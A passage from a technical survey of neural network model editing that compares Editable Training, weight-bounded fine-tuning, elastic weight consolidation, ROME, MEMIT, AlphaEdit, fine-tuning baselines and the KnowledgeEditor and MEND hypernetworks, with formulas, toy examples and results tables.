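Preparing a large network for editing mostly did not make it less accurate. On CIFAR-10, test error was 6.31 percent for the prepared network and 6.3 percent for the ordinary one. BLEU translation scores did not fall, and on ImageNet the prepared networks were about as accurate as the distilled ones. But CIFAR-10 error rose to 7.19 percent when the locality term was given more weight, so accuracy and editability can compete even in a network with millions of weights. Sinitsin and colleagues also found that the side effects of edits varied in more independent ways in the prepared network, which they took as a sign that it uses more of its capacity. That evidence is indirect, because it doesn't measure how much capacity the ordinary network had left over.

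Equal accuracy, like low drawdown, does not rule out changed predictions. Two networks that each get 6.3 percent of images wrong could disagree on as many as 12.6 percent. This matters for a network already in use, but hardly matters for one trained from scratch, which has no earlier version to preserve. DenseNet-169 with the extra block went from 25.47 to 24.38 percent error during preparation, so its answers changed on at least 545 of the 50,000 test images. An average edit afterwards caused about 480 extra errors. The changes during preparation were improvements on balance, and distillation alone brought the same ones. Even so, an application that relied on the old answers would have to be tested again.

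### Editability in training, 2025 and 2026

The idea has survived on a small scale. In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, Ropinski and Kranz (November 2026) still counted only a few works that aim for editability during training. These works have kept the simulated update and changed the method around it.

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025), in *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, start from the observation that language models use a new fact better when it is in the prompt than when they are fine-tuned on it. They trained Llama 3.2 1B so that one gradient step on a passage would have the same effect as putting the passage in the prompt. During training, the model takes a trial step on the passage, and the loss is the KL divergence between its answers after the step and the original model's answers with the passage in the prompt. A second term preserves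 general language ability before the step, but no term penalises the step for disrupting the model's other behaviour.

On questions about Wikipedia passages, the original model answered 87.7 percent correctly with the passage in the prompt and 47.3 percent after a gradient step on the passage instead. One version of the advance training, which used the correct answers as its target, raised accuracy after the gradient step to 58.6 percent. Accuracy rose to 72.0 percent when Zhang and colleagues limited both the advance training and the later gradient step to a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the weights.

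The gains did not extend far beyond the conditions the model was prepared for. A model prepared for updates on single passages scored 39.6 percent after a joint update on 16 passages, compared with 42.6 percent for the unprepared model. Preparation on one data set gave almost no improvement on another. Preparation also altered the model's behavior, consistent with the objection. When asked which Scottish city a museum was considering for a new gallery, the original model answered "Dundee", while one prepared on encyclopedia text began a long sentence in encyclopedia style. Memory use remained a problem, since a batch of 16 examples nearly filled the memory of an 80-gigabyte processor.

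Two projects apply the same kind of training to other parts of the process. *Retrievable Gradients* (2026) describes ReGrad, which stores gradients computed from documents and applies the relevant ones when the model needs them. Without meta-learning, the gradients made answers worse than no update for every model size and benchmark. With meta-learning, they improved answers, and relevant gradients helped significantly more than random ones. *MetaKE* (2026) combines a simulated edit with an edit loss and a KL locality loss, much as Editable Training does. But it tunes the target that the editor writes into the model and leaves the starting weights unchanged, which removes the main objection.

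Ropinski and Kranz return to image classifiers, with a new kind of editor. A language model, working as an agent, inspects a classifier's activations and weights and rewrites some of them by hand, without gradients. It receives a few images with the labels they should have, and 64 others whose predictions should stay the same. In a preliminary study, such agents mostly changed the final layer, so the researchers designed Edit-Ready Training to rehearse changes of that kind. One of its two rules is

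$$W' = W + \beta\,(e_t - e_y)\, d^{\top}$$

Here $W$ holds the weights of the final layer, $e_t$ and $e_y$ select the rows of the new and the old class, and $d$ marks the eight features that most distinguish the images to be relabelled from the others. The edit raises the new class's weights on these features by $\beta$ and lowers the old class's by the same amount, with $\beta$ just large enough to change the average prediction. Because the edit is a formula rather than a gradient step, training through it needs no second-order gradients. The edit loss uses images of the same concept that were not used to make the edit, so it rewards generalization, which the 2020 objective did not.

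The comparison included Editable Training, restricted to the final layer, and label smoothing, a common technique that makes a network's output scores less extreme. Each method's score is the share of successful changes minus the share of side effects, so a perfect score is 1.

| Training | GPT-6 Astra, mean of nine settings | Claude Opus 5.5, mean of nine settings | Opus, bird species | Opus, confused classes | Opus, misread sketches |
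|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Label smoothing | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Editable Training | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Edit-Ready Training | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

The last three columns are single settings: moving a bird species to another class, separating two classes that the network confuses, and correcting misclassified sketches. Preparation helped most where ordinary networks were hard to edit, though Editable Training worsened results on sketches. Edit-Ready Training did slightly better than Editable Training on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The benefit from Editable Training is notable because it prepares a network for edits made by gradient steps, and the agents took none. In one setting, Opus changed the weights of ordinary networks about five times as much as those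 of prepared ones, which suggests that preparation shapes features in a way that suits more than one editor.

These networks also give the best recent evidence on the objection. Before any edit, networks prepared in either way were within about two percentage points of ordinary networks' accuracy on two of the four data sets, and four to six points more accurate on the bird images. On the sketch data, however, Edit-Ready Training lowered the accuracy of one type of network from 90 to 85 percent, perhaps because the researchers had tuned its settings on other data. Preparation can therefore reduce accuracy even when a network has spare capacity.

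Some of the benefit depended on rehearsing the same concept that later needed changing. When training left out the eight bird species that Opus would later relabel, Opus's score on networks with Edit-Ready Training fell by 0.08 but stayed clearly above its score on ordinary networks. The benefit also depended on which model did the editing. Three models with downloadable weights, two of them much weaker at the task than Opus, did not reliably benefit from any form of preparation.

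## Limiting how far an edit may move the weights

Editable Training alters a model before anyone asks for a correction. Zhu and colleagues worked without this preparation and restricted the edit itself. They fine-tuned the model only on the changed facts, and after every step they pulled back any weight that had moved more than a fixed distance from its original value. Most of their tests used BERT, a language model Google released in 2018 that fills in hidden words in a text.

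### From a bound on the loss to a bound on the weights

Suppose a model has memorised a set of facts $\mathcal{F}$, and an edit is meant to replace a subset $\mathcal{S}$ with new facts $\mathcal{M}$. After the edit, the model should have memorised $(\mathcal{F} \setminus \mathcal{S}) \cup \mathcal{M}$. Each fact comes with training sentences in which a blank hides the object. For example, a Wikipedia sentence about the dancer Natalie Lowe has a blank in place of "Sydney". To change her birthplace, Zhu and colleagues made "London" the right answer in all the training sentences for that fact, then tested the model on a plainer sentence saying where she was born. They drew each new object from those that occur with the same relation, so they replaced a birthplace with another birthplace.

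Ideally, the editor would solve this problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \bar L_{\mathrm{new}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar L_{\mathrm{rest}}(\theta) - \bar L_{\mathrm{rest}}(\theta_0) \le \delta$$

Here $\theta_0$ holds the old weights, $\bar L_{\mathrm{new}}$ is the average loss on the training sentences for the new facts, and $\bar L_{\mathrm{rest}}$ is the average loss on the sentences for the facts that should stay. The edit makes the new facts as probable as possible while raising the average loss on the others by at most $\delta$. Checking this constraint would require running the model on all the other sentences repeatedly. T-REx, the larger of the paper's two data sets, has about 1.28 million training sentences for 34,039 facts.

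Zhu and colleagues therefore used a cheaper constraint. The loss is a continuous function of the weights, so it can't change much while the weights stay close enough to their old values:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \bar L_{\mathrm{new}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\theta - \theta_0\| \le \delta$$

They tried two ways of measuring the distance between the old and new weights. The $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line distance. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change in any single weight, and it gave more stable results.

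This constraint needs no data about the other facts, so the computation an edit needs depends only on how many facts change. But in the ideal problem $\delta$ is the rise in loss that the user will tolerate, whereas here it is a distance. Nobody knows in advance how much a given distance will raise the loss, so users have to find a good value by trial. If $\delta$ is too small, the model doesn't learn the new facts, and if it is too large, the method becomes ordinary fine-tuning.

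### Clipping the weights after each step

The editor enforces the bound by projection. It takes a normal training step (with Adam, in this case) and then moves the weights to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, this means clipping each weight's total change to the range from $-\delta$ to $\delta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta_0 + \min\big(\max(\theta - \theta_0, -\delta), \delta\big)$$

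For the $\ell_2$ norm, the editor shrinks the whole change by a common factor until its length is $\delta$.

The two-weight classifier from the earlier example has weights (1, −1) and wrongly puts the input (2, 1) in class A with a score of 1. A gradient step of size 0.25 changes the weights by (−0.5, −0.25). With $\delta$ = 0.4, the editor clips the first change to −0.4 and keeps the second, so the weights become (0.6, −1.25). The score at (2, 1) is now −0.05, so the classifier correctly puts the input in class B.

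| Bound $\delta$ | Weights after one step | Score at (2, 1) | Score at (1.5, 1) | Score at (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | (1, −1) | 1 | 0.5 | −3 |
| None | (0.5, −1.25) | −0.25 | −0.5 | −3 |
| 0.4 | (0.6, −1.25) | −0.05 | −0.35 | −3.1 |
| 0.3 | (0.7, −1.25) | 0.15 | −0.2 | −3.2 |

With $\delta$ = 0.3 the edit fails, even with more steps. A second step takes the weights to (0.7, −1.3), where both changes have reached the bound and the score is still 0.1. The neighbouring input (1.5, 1) has nevertheless moved from class A to class B, so a tight bound can prevent the correction without preventing its side effects. Clipping also changes the direction of the step, so the score at (−1, 2) now changes slightly, although the unclipped step did not change it.

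### Thirty-two facts in BERT

BERT-Base has 110 million weights in twelve stacked Transformer blocks. As released, it answered 28.85 percent of the T-REx test questions correctly. Zhu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on the original facts, raising its accuracy to 50.50 percent, and then replaced 32 facts.

Without a bound, the edit wiped out most of what the fine-tuned model knew. Depending on whether they trained the first, a middle or the last block, the model got 77.5 to 82.5 percent of the changed facts right but only 0.37, 15.09 or 1.12 percent of the others. When they edited the released model without the extra fine-tuning, accuracy on the other facts fell below 1 percent for all three blocks. (A network with random weights, trained on the same 32 facts, got about 20 percent of them right, so a fifth of the score on changed facts requires no prior knowledge of language.)

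With a bound on how far the last block's weights could move, the fine-tuned model got 77.84 percent of the changed facts right and 43.40 percent of the unchanged ones. Training a single block worked better than training all twelve. The last block was the best one to train in the fine-tuned model, and the first was best in the released model. ALBERT, a relative of BERT, uses the same weights in every block, so an edit can't be confined to one of them. Its accuracy on the unchanged facts fell from 47.96 to 25.56 percent, while BERT-Large's fell from 51.39 to 44.70 percent.

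For the released BERT-Base, the paper gives the results for three different bounds on the first block:

| Bound $\delta$ | Changed facts | Other facts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15.63% | 27.78% | 21.71% |
| 0.002 | 58.13% | 23.51% | 40.82% |
| 0.004 | 71.25% | 17.69% | 44.47% |

The paper's summary of best results lists the last average as 47.47 percent, but the average of its two figures is 44.47 percent. The misprint does not affect the choice of bound.

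The choice of average matters more, because it gives 32 changed facts the same weight as roughly 34,000 others. Raising the bound from 0.002 to 0.004 gains about four changed facts and loses about 2,000 others, yet the average rises. Even in the better case, where accuracy on the other facts fell from 50.50 to 43.40 percent, the model lost about 2,400 correct answers and gained 25. The bound prevented the collapse seen without it, but a user who wanted to correct a few facts in a working product would be unlikely to accept this result.

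Zhu and colleagues also tried adding sentences about unchanged facts to every training batch. With the bound in place, accuracy on the other facts rose from 43.40 to 46.47 percent, but accuracy on the changed facts fell from 77.84 to 74.31, so the average stayed about the same. They attribute this to the imbalance between the two sets. In a run with 512 changed facts, the model was trained on only about a tenth of the unchanged sentences while going through the changed ones ten times. When they drew batches at random from the whole altered data set, the model learned only about half of the changed facts, which roughly matched its accuracy on facts in general.

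### Giving important weights less room

A uniform bound allows every weight the same movement, although some weights matter much more than others to the model's existing knowledge. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017 against catastrophic forgetting, takes this into account. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \, (\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2$$

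The factor $F_i$ measures how important weight $i$ is for the earlier task, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. An unimportant weight can move far while adding little to the penalty.

Sinitsin and colleagues used this penalty as a baseline on their ordinary CIFAR-10 network, editing only the third chain of layers. With RMSProp, the penalty reduced drawdown from 1.77 to 1.24 percentage points, but the share of successful edits fell from 100 to 98.1 percent and an edit took about one more step. The penalty helped plain gradient descent much more, reducing drawdown from 5.3 to 1.92 points when editing the same layers, and every edit succeeded. It requires no special training beforehand, but it did not match Editable Training, which reached a drawdown of 0.86 points.

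Zhu and colleagues derived a similar constraint from their ideal problem. For a small edit, the loss on the unchanged facts rises by approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^{\top} H \Delta\theta$, as in Liu and colleagues' later account of forgetting. For the usual training loss, Zhu and colleagues identify $H$ with the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to changes in the weights. Elastic weight consolidation keeps only one number per weight from this matrix. In BERT, constraining edits with an approximation of the Fisher information worked no better than the simple $\ell_\infty$ bound.

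The two results don't conflict. Sinitsin and colleagues compared the weighted penalty with no penalty at all, while Zhu and colleagues compared it with a well-tuned bound, so a uniform penalty might also have helped on CIFAR-10. The BERT result is also a weak test of the theory. Zhu and colleagues estimated the Fisher information from batches of 128 examples because an exact calculation required too much computation. The approximation also assumes small changes, and an edit that lowers accuracy on all other facts by several points is probably too large for it.

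### Close in weights, far apart in outputs

De Cao and colleagues object to measuring an edit by how far it moves the weights. A language model is highly nonlinear, so a tiny change in the weights may alter its output for many inputs. They argue that the constraint should apply directly to the outputs.

KnowledgeEditor is a network trained to compute weight changes. One version was trained to keep the change small in the $\ell_2$ norm. It made 99.10 percent of the requested changes in a fact-checking model, but the edited model kept only 45.10 percent of its original predictions on other claims. Fact-checking has only two possible answers, true and false, so random guessing would have matched about half of the original predictions. In question answering, the edited model kept 46.66 percent of its original predictions.

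These figures belong to a learned editor with a norm constraint and say little about constrained fine-tuning, which De Cao and colleagues tested separately:

| Norm-based method | Fact-checking: success | Fact-checking: predictions kept | Question answering: success | Question answering: predictions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned editor, $\ell_2$ constraint | 99.10% | 45.10% | 99.10% | 46.66% |
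| Constrained fine-tuning, first layer | 100% | 99.44% | 81.44% | 92.86% |
| Constrained fine-tuning, all layers | 100% | 94.07% | 80.65% | 95.56% |

Constrained fine-tuning preserved most predictions. In question answering, it preserved far more than the same fine-tuning of all layers without a bound, which kept 67.55 percent, but it failed to make about one correction in five. The range of bounds tested may partly explain these failures. De Cao and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 0.001, and with a bound of 0.001, Zhu and colleagues had changed only 15.63 percent of facts in the released BERT. The models and tasks differ, but a looser bound might have made more corrections succeed and preserved fewer predictions.

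The fine-tuning baseline also stops as soon as the prediction changes, while the learned editor makes its change in a single step. This may explain why a norm constraint did so much worse in the learned editor. The experiment supports the claim that a small distance in weights does not guarantee similar outputs, but it also shows that a bound can work tolerably well when the edit follows the gradient and stops early.

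### ROME and MEMIT: a distance weighted by activations

Constraining a network's outputs requires checking them on other inputs, which Zhu and colleagues wanted to avoid. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a compromise called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It preserves the output of a single layer, which requires only a summary of that layer's typical inputs.

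Each Transformer block of a GPT model contains a feed-forward part with two weight matrices. ROME treats the second matrix, $W$, as a memory that maps a key to a value. The key $k$ is the vector that enters the matrix when the model processes the last part of a subject's name, such as "Space Needle", and the value $v = Wk$ contains the information the model recalls about that subject. Meng, Bau and colleagues chose a layer in the middle of the model because disturbing and restoring activations there affected the recall of facts most.

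An edit has three steps. To obtain the new key $k_*$, ROME averages the subject's key over a number of texts that end with the subject's name. To obtain the new value $v_*$, it searches by gradient descent for a vector that would make the model give the desired object, with a KL penalty to stop the model from forgetting what kind of thing the subject is. The weights don't change during this search. Finally, ROME computes the new matrix $\hat W$ in a single calculation. In the notation of Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, it solves

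$$\min_{\hat W} \; \|\hat W K_0 - W K_0\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

The columns of $K_0$ are keys from ordinary text, whose values should stay as they are. The solution is

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*}, \qquad C = K_0 K_0^{\top}$$

The matrix $C$ records how large each component of a key usually is and how the components vary together. ROME estimates it once from Wikipedia text and reuses it for every edit.

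For a weight change $\Delta = \hat W - W$, ROME minimises the trace of $\Delta C \Delta^{\top}$. This would be proportional to the squared $\ell_2$ distance if all components of the keys were equally strong and uncorrelated. But some directions are common in ordinary text and others are rare, and ROME penalises changes along the common ones more heavily.

Suppose the toy classifier's two inputs are uncorrelated, with mean squares of 4 and 1. To bring the score at (2, 1) from 1 to −0.25, ROME's formula changes the weights by (−0.3125, −0.625), while the gradient step changes them by (−0.5, −0.25). ROME's change is longer (0.70 compared with 0.56), but it alters the scores of typical inputs less, with a mean squared change of 0.78 compared with 1.06.

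ROME inserts one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) describe in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts many facts together. It replaces the strict condition on the new value with a second squared error:

$$\min_{\hat W} \; \lambda\,\|\hat W K_0 - W K_0\|^2 + \|\hat W K_1 - V_1\|^2$$

The matrices $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the keys and values of the new facts, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between preserving old values and storing new ones. MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers, six in the model GPT-J. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues say that spreading the change was inspired by Zhu and colleagues' 2020 observation that smaller weight changes make an edit more robust.

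Gupta and colleagues compared the two methods without this spreading, with each method editing one fact in one layer. Both scored 92.34 out of 100 overall on GPT-J, and their overall scores on the other two models differed by less than one point. So it makes little difference to a single edit whether the method forces the new value exactly or only approximately.

The preservation term protects the average over a sample of keys, so an edit can still cause errors on particular facts. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli edited GPT-J repeatedly, one fact at a time. Accuracy on facts about related subjects declined steadily with both ROME and MEMIT. GPT-J lost only about a third as many earlier edits with MEMIT as with ROME.

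### AlphaEdit: directions that preserved inputs do not use

Both methods trade the new facts against the old ones, so they allow some damage to the old facts if the correction requires it. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) aims to remove this trade-off by permitting only changes $\Delta$ for which $\Delta K_0 = 0$, so that every preserved key still produces its old value. Such changes lie in the null space of $K_0$.

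To find it, AlphaEdit decomposes the matrix $K_0K_0^{\top}$ into independent directions (its eigenvectors), each with a number that shows how much the preserved keys use that direction. It keeps the directions whose number is zero and builds from them a matrix $P$, which removes every other component from a proposed change. The editor then solves

$$\min_{\Delta} \; \|(W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2$$

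The last term protects earlier edits, whose keys are $K_p$. The middle term is an ordinary penalty on the size of the weight change. This is the 2020 idea, but here it plays a minor role, keeping the calculation stable.

For the toy classifier, the earlier change of (−2.5, 3.75) is an edit of this kind, with (1.5, 1) as the only preserved input. It leaves the score at (1.5, 1) unchanged but shifts the score at (−1, 2), which is not preserved, by 10. If (−1, 2) must be preserved too, the edit is impossible, because any change to the weights would alter at least one of the two scores.

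The same difficulty arises in real layers. AlphaEdit estimates $K_0$ from 100,000 facts. In GPT-2 XL, a key has 6,400 components, and Gupta and colleagues point out that any sample with at least 6,400 independent keys uses every direction. They note that this is always so in practice, so the exact null space is empty. AlphaEdit works because it also keeps directions with eigenvalues up to 0.01, which the preserved keys use only slightly. Fang and colleagues' proof that preserved knowledge stays unchanged therefore holds for an ideal version of the method, while the working version preserves it approximately.

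Their measurements fit this reading. They replaced 2,000 facts in the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, in batches of 100, and tested the model on related subjects whose facts should have stayed the same. Before the edits, the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one in 89.48 percent of cases. Afterwards the share was 67.88 percent with AlphaEdit and 51.56 percent with MEMIT. AlphaEdit's projection prevented much of the damage, but the share still fell by about a quarter.

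### Constrained fine-tuning as a baseline

Most papers on these methods include fine-tuning as a baseline, and several credit it to Zhu and colleagues. Meng, Bau and colleagues tested fine-tuning in a single layer, with and without an $\ell_\infty$ bound. For these tests they built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements with paraphrases and with questions about similar subjects. An answer counts as right when the model gives it a higher probability than the rival answer.

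| Editor | GPT-2 XL: new fact | GPT-2 XL: paraphrases | GPT-2 XL: similar subjects | GPT-J: new fact | GPT-J: paraphrases | GPT-J: similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% | 100% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

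On GPT-J, the bound protected facts about similar subjects almost as well as ROME did, but the new fact carried over to less than half of the paraphrases. After constrained fine-tuning on the false fact that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text in one context saying that he had helped to develop vaccines and in another that he had discovered radium. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from the two methods and were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's as more consistent with the new fact, though they found the texts from constrained fine-tuning somewhat more fluent.

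Constrained fine-tuning still had the second-best combined score on both models, behind ROME and ahead of the learned editors in the comparison. Its failure on paraphrases may also be partly due to the training data. A fact in T-REx has on average 38 supporting sentences, and BERT answered most of the changed questions correctly when they were reworded, whereas on CounterFact the editor learns from a single statement. De Cao and colleagues, who also trained on one wording, saw the same weakness in fact-checking, where constrained fine-tuning of the first layer worked on only 40.30 percent of paraphrases.

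The methods ranked differently with thousands of edits. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J using MEMIT, ROME and fine-tuning. Their fine-tuning used weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, in place of the bound. MEMIT got 96.7 percent of the facts right, fine-tuning 69.6 percent and ROME 21.0 percent. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning did better than ROME because it learned all the facts together, while ROME inserted them one after another.

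### Fine-tuning re-examined, 2024 and 2025

Later work found that much of fine-tuning's poor reputation came from how researchers had run it. In *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024), Gangadhar and Stratos trained only on the words of the new answer and added more training examples for each fact. With these two changes, fine-tuning matched or beat specialised editors at changing many facts at once, and did fairly well on single facts.

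Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, traced the problem to the order of training. Editing software usually trains on one fact until the model has learned it, then moves to the next and never returns, whereas ordinary fine-tuning goes through all the examples several times. They compared the two approaches on 1,000 questions, changing only the order. In Llama 3, the success rate of one fine-tuning method, FT-M, rose from 75.3 to 99.7 percent, and that of another, AdaLoRA, from 3.8 to 90.5 percent. Tracking groups of 200 facts showed that success on earlier groups fell as the model learned later ones. Training on several examples per step instead of one then reduced the damage to the model's general abilities.

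The baseline that Yang, Tang and colleagues credit to Zhu and colleagues still failed with the better training order, with a success rate between 0 and 0.6 percent on three models and two data sets. Yang, Tang and colleagues explain that this version trains only on the last token (a word or part of a word) of the answer. That would do no harm on T-REx, where every answer is a single token, but it fails when the model has to write out a longer name. The result therefore reveals a fault in the later implementation and does not show that limiting how far the weights move fails. The bad training order did not come from the 2020 paper either. For their run with 512 facts, Zhu and colleagues made ten passes over the data in batches of 128, much like the procedure that the 2025 paper restores.

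For the best results, Yang, Tang and colleagues also searched for the best place to train. Llama 3 alone offered 160 combinations of layer and component. Almost any of them could learn the new facts, and a single matrix in one of the later layers usually did the least harm to other abilities. Training the whole model did so badly that they left it out, which agrees with the finding of 2020 that one block is better than all twelve. Their final method, LocFT-BF, combines the training order, the batches and the choice of location, with no explicit bound on the weights. They tested it against other editors on 3,000 facts from zsRE, a question-answering data set:

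| Editor | Llama 3 8B: success | Llama 3 8B: general ability | Mistral 7B: success | Mistral 7B: general ability | Qwen2.5 7B: success | Qwen2.5 7B: general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.26 | – | 44.82 | – | 58.52 |
| MEMIT | 26.23% | 25.67 | 24.30% | 18.11 | 39.57% | 47.87 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.50% | 54.71 | 3.30% | 15.13 | 2.70% | 16.31 |
| LocFT-BF | 98.97% | 57.04 | 98.93% | 42.73 | 98.87% | 59.07 |

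General ability is the average score on five standard tests, including school mathematics and translation. AlphaEdit preserved it well in Llama 3, one of the models on which Fang and colleagues had developed the method, but ruined the other two models. A possible reason is that the fixed cutoff of 0.01 does not suit every model's activations. Even in Llama 3, AlphaEdit's success rate was far below the 94.47 percent that Fang and colleagues had measured on the same data set after 2,000 edits. This test used more edits and was harder, because the model had to write the whole answer itself. In the usual test, the model receives the correct beginning of the answer and only has to predict each next token.

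The comparison favours fine-tuning by letting it go through all the facts several times. To do this, the editor must keep every earlier request and retrain on the whole collection when a new one arrives, or wait to gather a batch. Yang, Tang and colleagues consider the added computation small, at less than a second per edit. On CounterFact, LocFT-BF gave the new fact for only 11.77 percent of paraphrases in Qwen2.5, compared with 40.90 percent for MEMIT. The paraphrases in that test begin with irrelevant text, and MEMIT adds random text of this kind when it computes an edit. With similar text added to its training data, LocFT-BF did better than both MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

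## Training a second network to compute the edit

KnowledgeEditor and MEND, two editors from 2021, each use thousands of practice corrections to train a separate network that computes edits. Researchers call a network that computes weights, or changes to weights, for another network a hypernetwork. Because the training happens in the separate network, the original model keeps its weights until the first real edit. Editable Training also learns from practice edits, but it changes the model in advance. Constrained fine-tuning leaves the model unchanged until someone requests a correction, but it computes every edit by the same fixed rule.

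### Reasons for leaving the model alone

De Cao and colleagues accept that Sinitsin and colleagues could retrain their translation model, but few users of a pre-trained language model could repeat its training. They also object that Editable Training has many settings to tune, and that its locality loss only penalises changes to other predictions, whereas they would prefer a strict limit on those changes.

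Mitchell and colleagues also argue that a separate editor uses less memory, because it needs gradients only for the layers it will change. Even if an edit will change only the last layer, Editable Training has to train all the earlier layers to make the last layer's gradient useful. In theory, one editor could also serve several models, whereas Editable Training has to prepare each model separately.

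A disadvantage of a separate editor is that it has to work with the model's existing features, and can only choose a better weight change. Editable Training can change those features so that the gradients of unrelated inputs overlap less.

### KnowledgeEditor: rescaling the gradient

KnowledgeEditor receives a question, the model's old answer and the new answer. A small recurrent network reads the three texts and condenses them into one vector. For each weight matrix $W$ in the language model, five further small networks turn this vector into four vectors, $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\kappa$, and a single number $\eta$. KnowledgeEditor also computes the ordinary gradient of the loss for the new answer, and combines everything into a weight change:

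$$\Delta W = \sigma(\eta)\,\big(A \odot \nabla_W \mathcal{L} + B\big), \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}(\alpha)\,\gamma^{\top}, \quad B = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta)\,\kappa^{\top}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The matrix $A$ rescales the gradient, and $B$ adds a change that doesn't depend on the gradient. The factor $\sigma(\eta)$ lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 0 leaves the whole weight matrix almost unchanged. Both $A$ and $B$ are outer products, in which every entry is one number from the first vector times one number from the second. A square matrix with a million entries therefore needs only 2,000 numbers. This restricts $A$ to multiplying each row and each column of the gradient by a factor.

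Even so, the editor is large. It has 54 million weights for BERT, which itself has 110 million.

The gradient was necessary. Without it, the editor took about ten times as long to train for fact-checking, and for question answering it never exceeded 75 percent success and 50 percent retain accuracy (the share of other inputs on which the prediction stays the same). Yet the trained editor's weight changes pointed in a very different direction from the gradient. Their average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was −0.018, compared with 0.451 for fine-tuning. De Cao and colleagues interpreted this cautiously because two directions in such a high-dimensional space are likely to be almost perpendicular anyway.

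### A limit that tightens during training

To train the editor's weights $\phi$, De Cao and colleagues solve

$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{\hat x \in \mathcal{P}} \mathcal{L}(\theta'; \hat x, a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{x' \in \mathcal{O}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x', \theta) \,\|\, p(y \mid x', \theta')\big) \le m$$

Here $\theta'$ holds the edited weights and $a$ is the new answer. The set $\mathcal{P}$ contains the question and, in one version of the editor, paraphrases of it. The set $\mathcal{O}$ contains other inputs, whose predictions should stay the same. The constraint has the same purpose as the locality loss in Editable Training, but it limits the total divergence to $m$.

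Solving this constrained problem exactly is impractical. The training procedure instead adds the violation of the limit to the loss, with a weight that grows while the violation lasts, and checks only a sample of the other inputs at each step. The limit therefore holds approximately and on average during training, but this does not guarantee that a particular later edit will stay within it. In this respect, the method differs less from a penalty than De Cao and colleagues suggest.

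The limit should be small, but if it starts very small, there may be no acceptable weight change for the editor to find. For fact-checking, training therefore starts with a limit of 0.1 and multiplies it by 0.8 whenever the editor succeeds on more than 90 percent of validation examples, until the limit reaches 0.001. For question answering, the limit falls from 0.001 to 0.00001.

### KnowledgeEditor compared with fine-tuning

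The fact-checking model was a BERT that labels claims as true or false, and each edit reversed one label. The question-answering model was BART, which writes its answer as text. For each question, De Cao and colleagues took the new answer from the model's list of likely alternatives. This probably made the edits easier, because the model already gave those answers fairly high probability.

| Editor | Fact-checking: success | Fact-checking: retain accuracy | Question answering: success | Question answering: retain accuracy |
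|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100% | 86.95% | 100% | 67.55% |
| Fine-tuning, first layer | 100% | 99.44% | 98.68% | 91.43% |
| KnowledgeEditor | 98.80% | 98.14% | 94.65% | 98.73% |
| KnowledgeEditor, repeated | 100% | 97.78% | 99.23% | 97.79% |

Fine-tuning all layers always succeeded, but it changed about 13 percent of the other fact-checking predictions and almost a third of the other answers. KnowledgeEditor changed less than 2 percent in both cases. Its success rate was slightly lower because it makes a single weight change and doesn't check the result. When De Cao and colleagues repeated the edit after each failure, as fine-tuning does, success rose to 100 percent on fact-checking and 99.23 percent on question answering, and retain accuracy fell by less than one point (last row).

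The comparison with fine-tuning a single layer is closer. In fact-checking, training only the first layer beat KnowledgeEditor on both measures. However, the correction then reached fewer than half of the reworded claims, compared with more than four fifths for KnowledgeEditor. Fine-tuning a single layer also requires a search for the right layer, a choice that KnowledgeEditor learns. In question answering, fine-tuning the first layer changed about 9 percent of the other answers, and KnowledgeEditor had a clear advantage.

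### Why one example's gradient is only two vectors

MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition) uses an editor network that takes only the fine-tuning gradient as input, not the text of the request, and turns it into a better weight change. For a 10,000 × 10,000 weight matrix, the gradient has 100 million entries, so even a simple linear map from it to two vectors of length 10,000 would need two trillion weights.

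The gradient for a single example contains far less information than its size suggests. Suppose a layer receives the vector $u$ and computes $z = Wu$, so that

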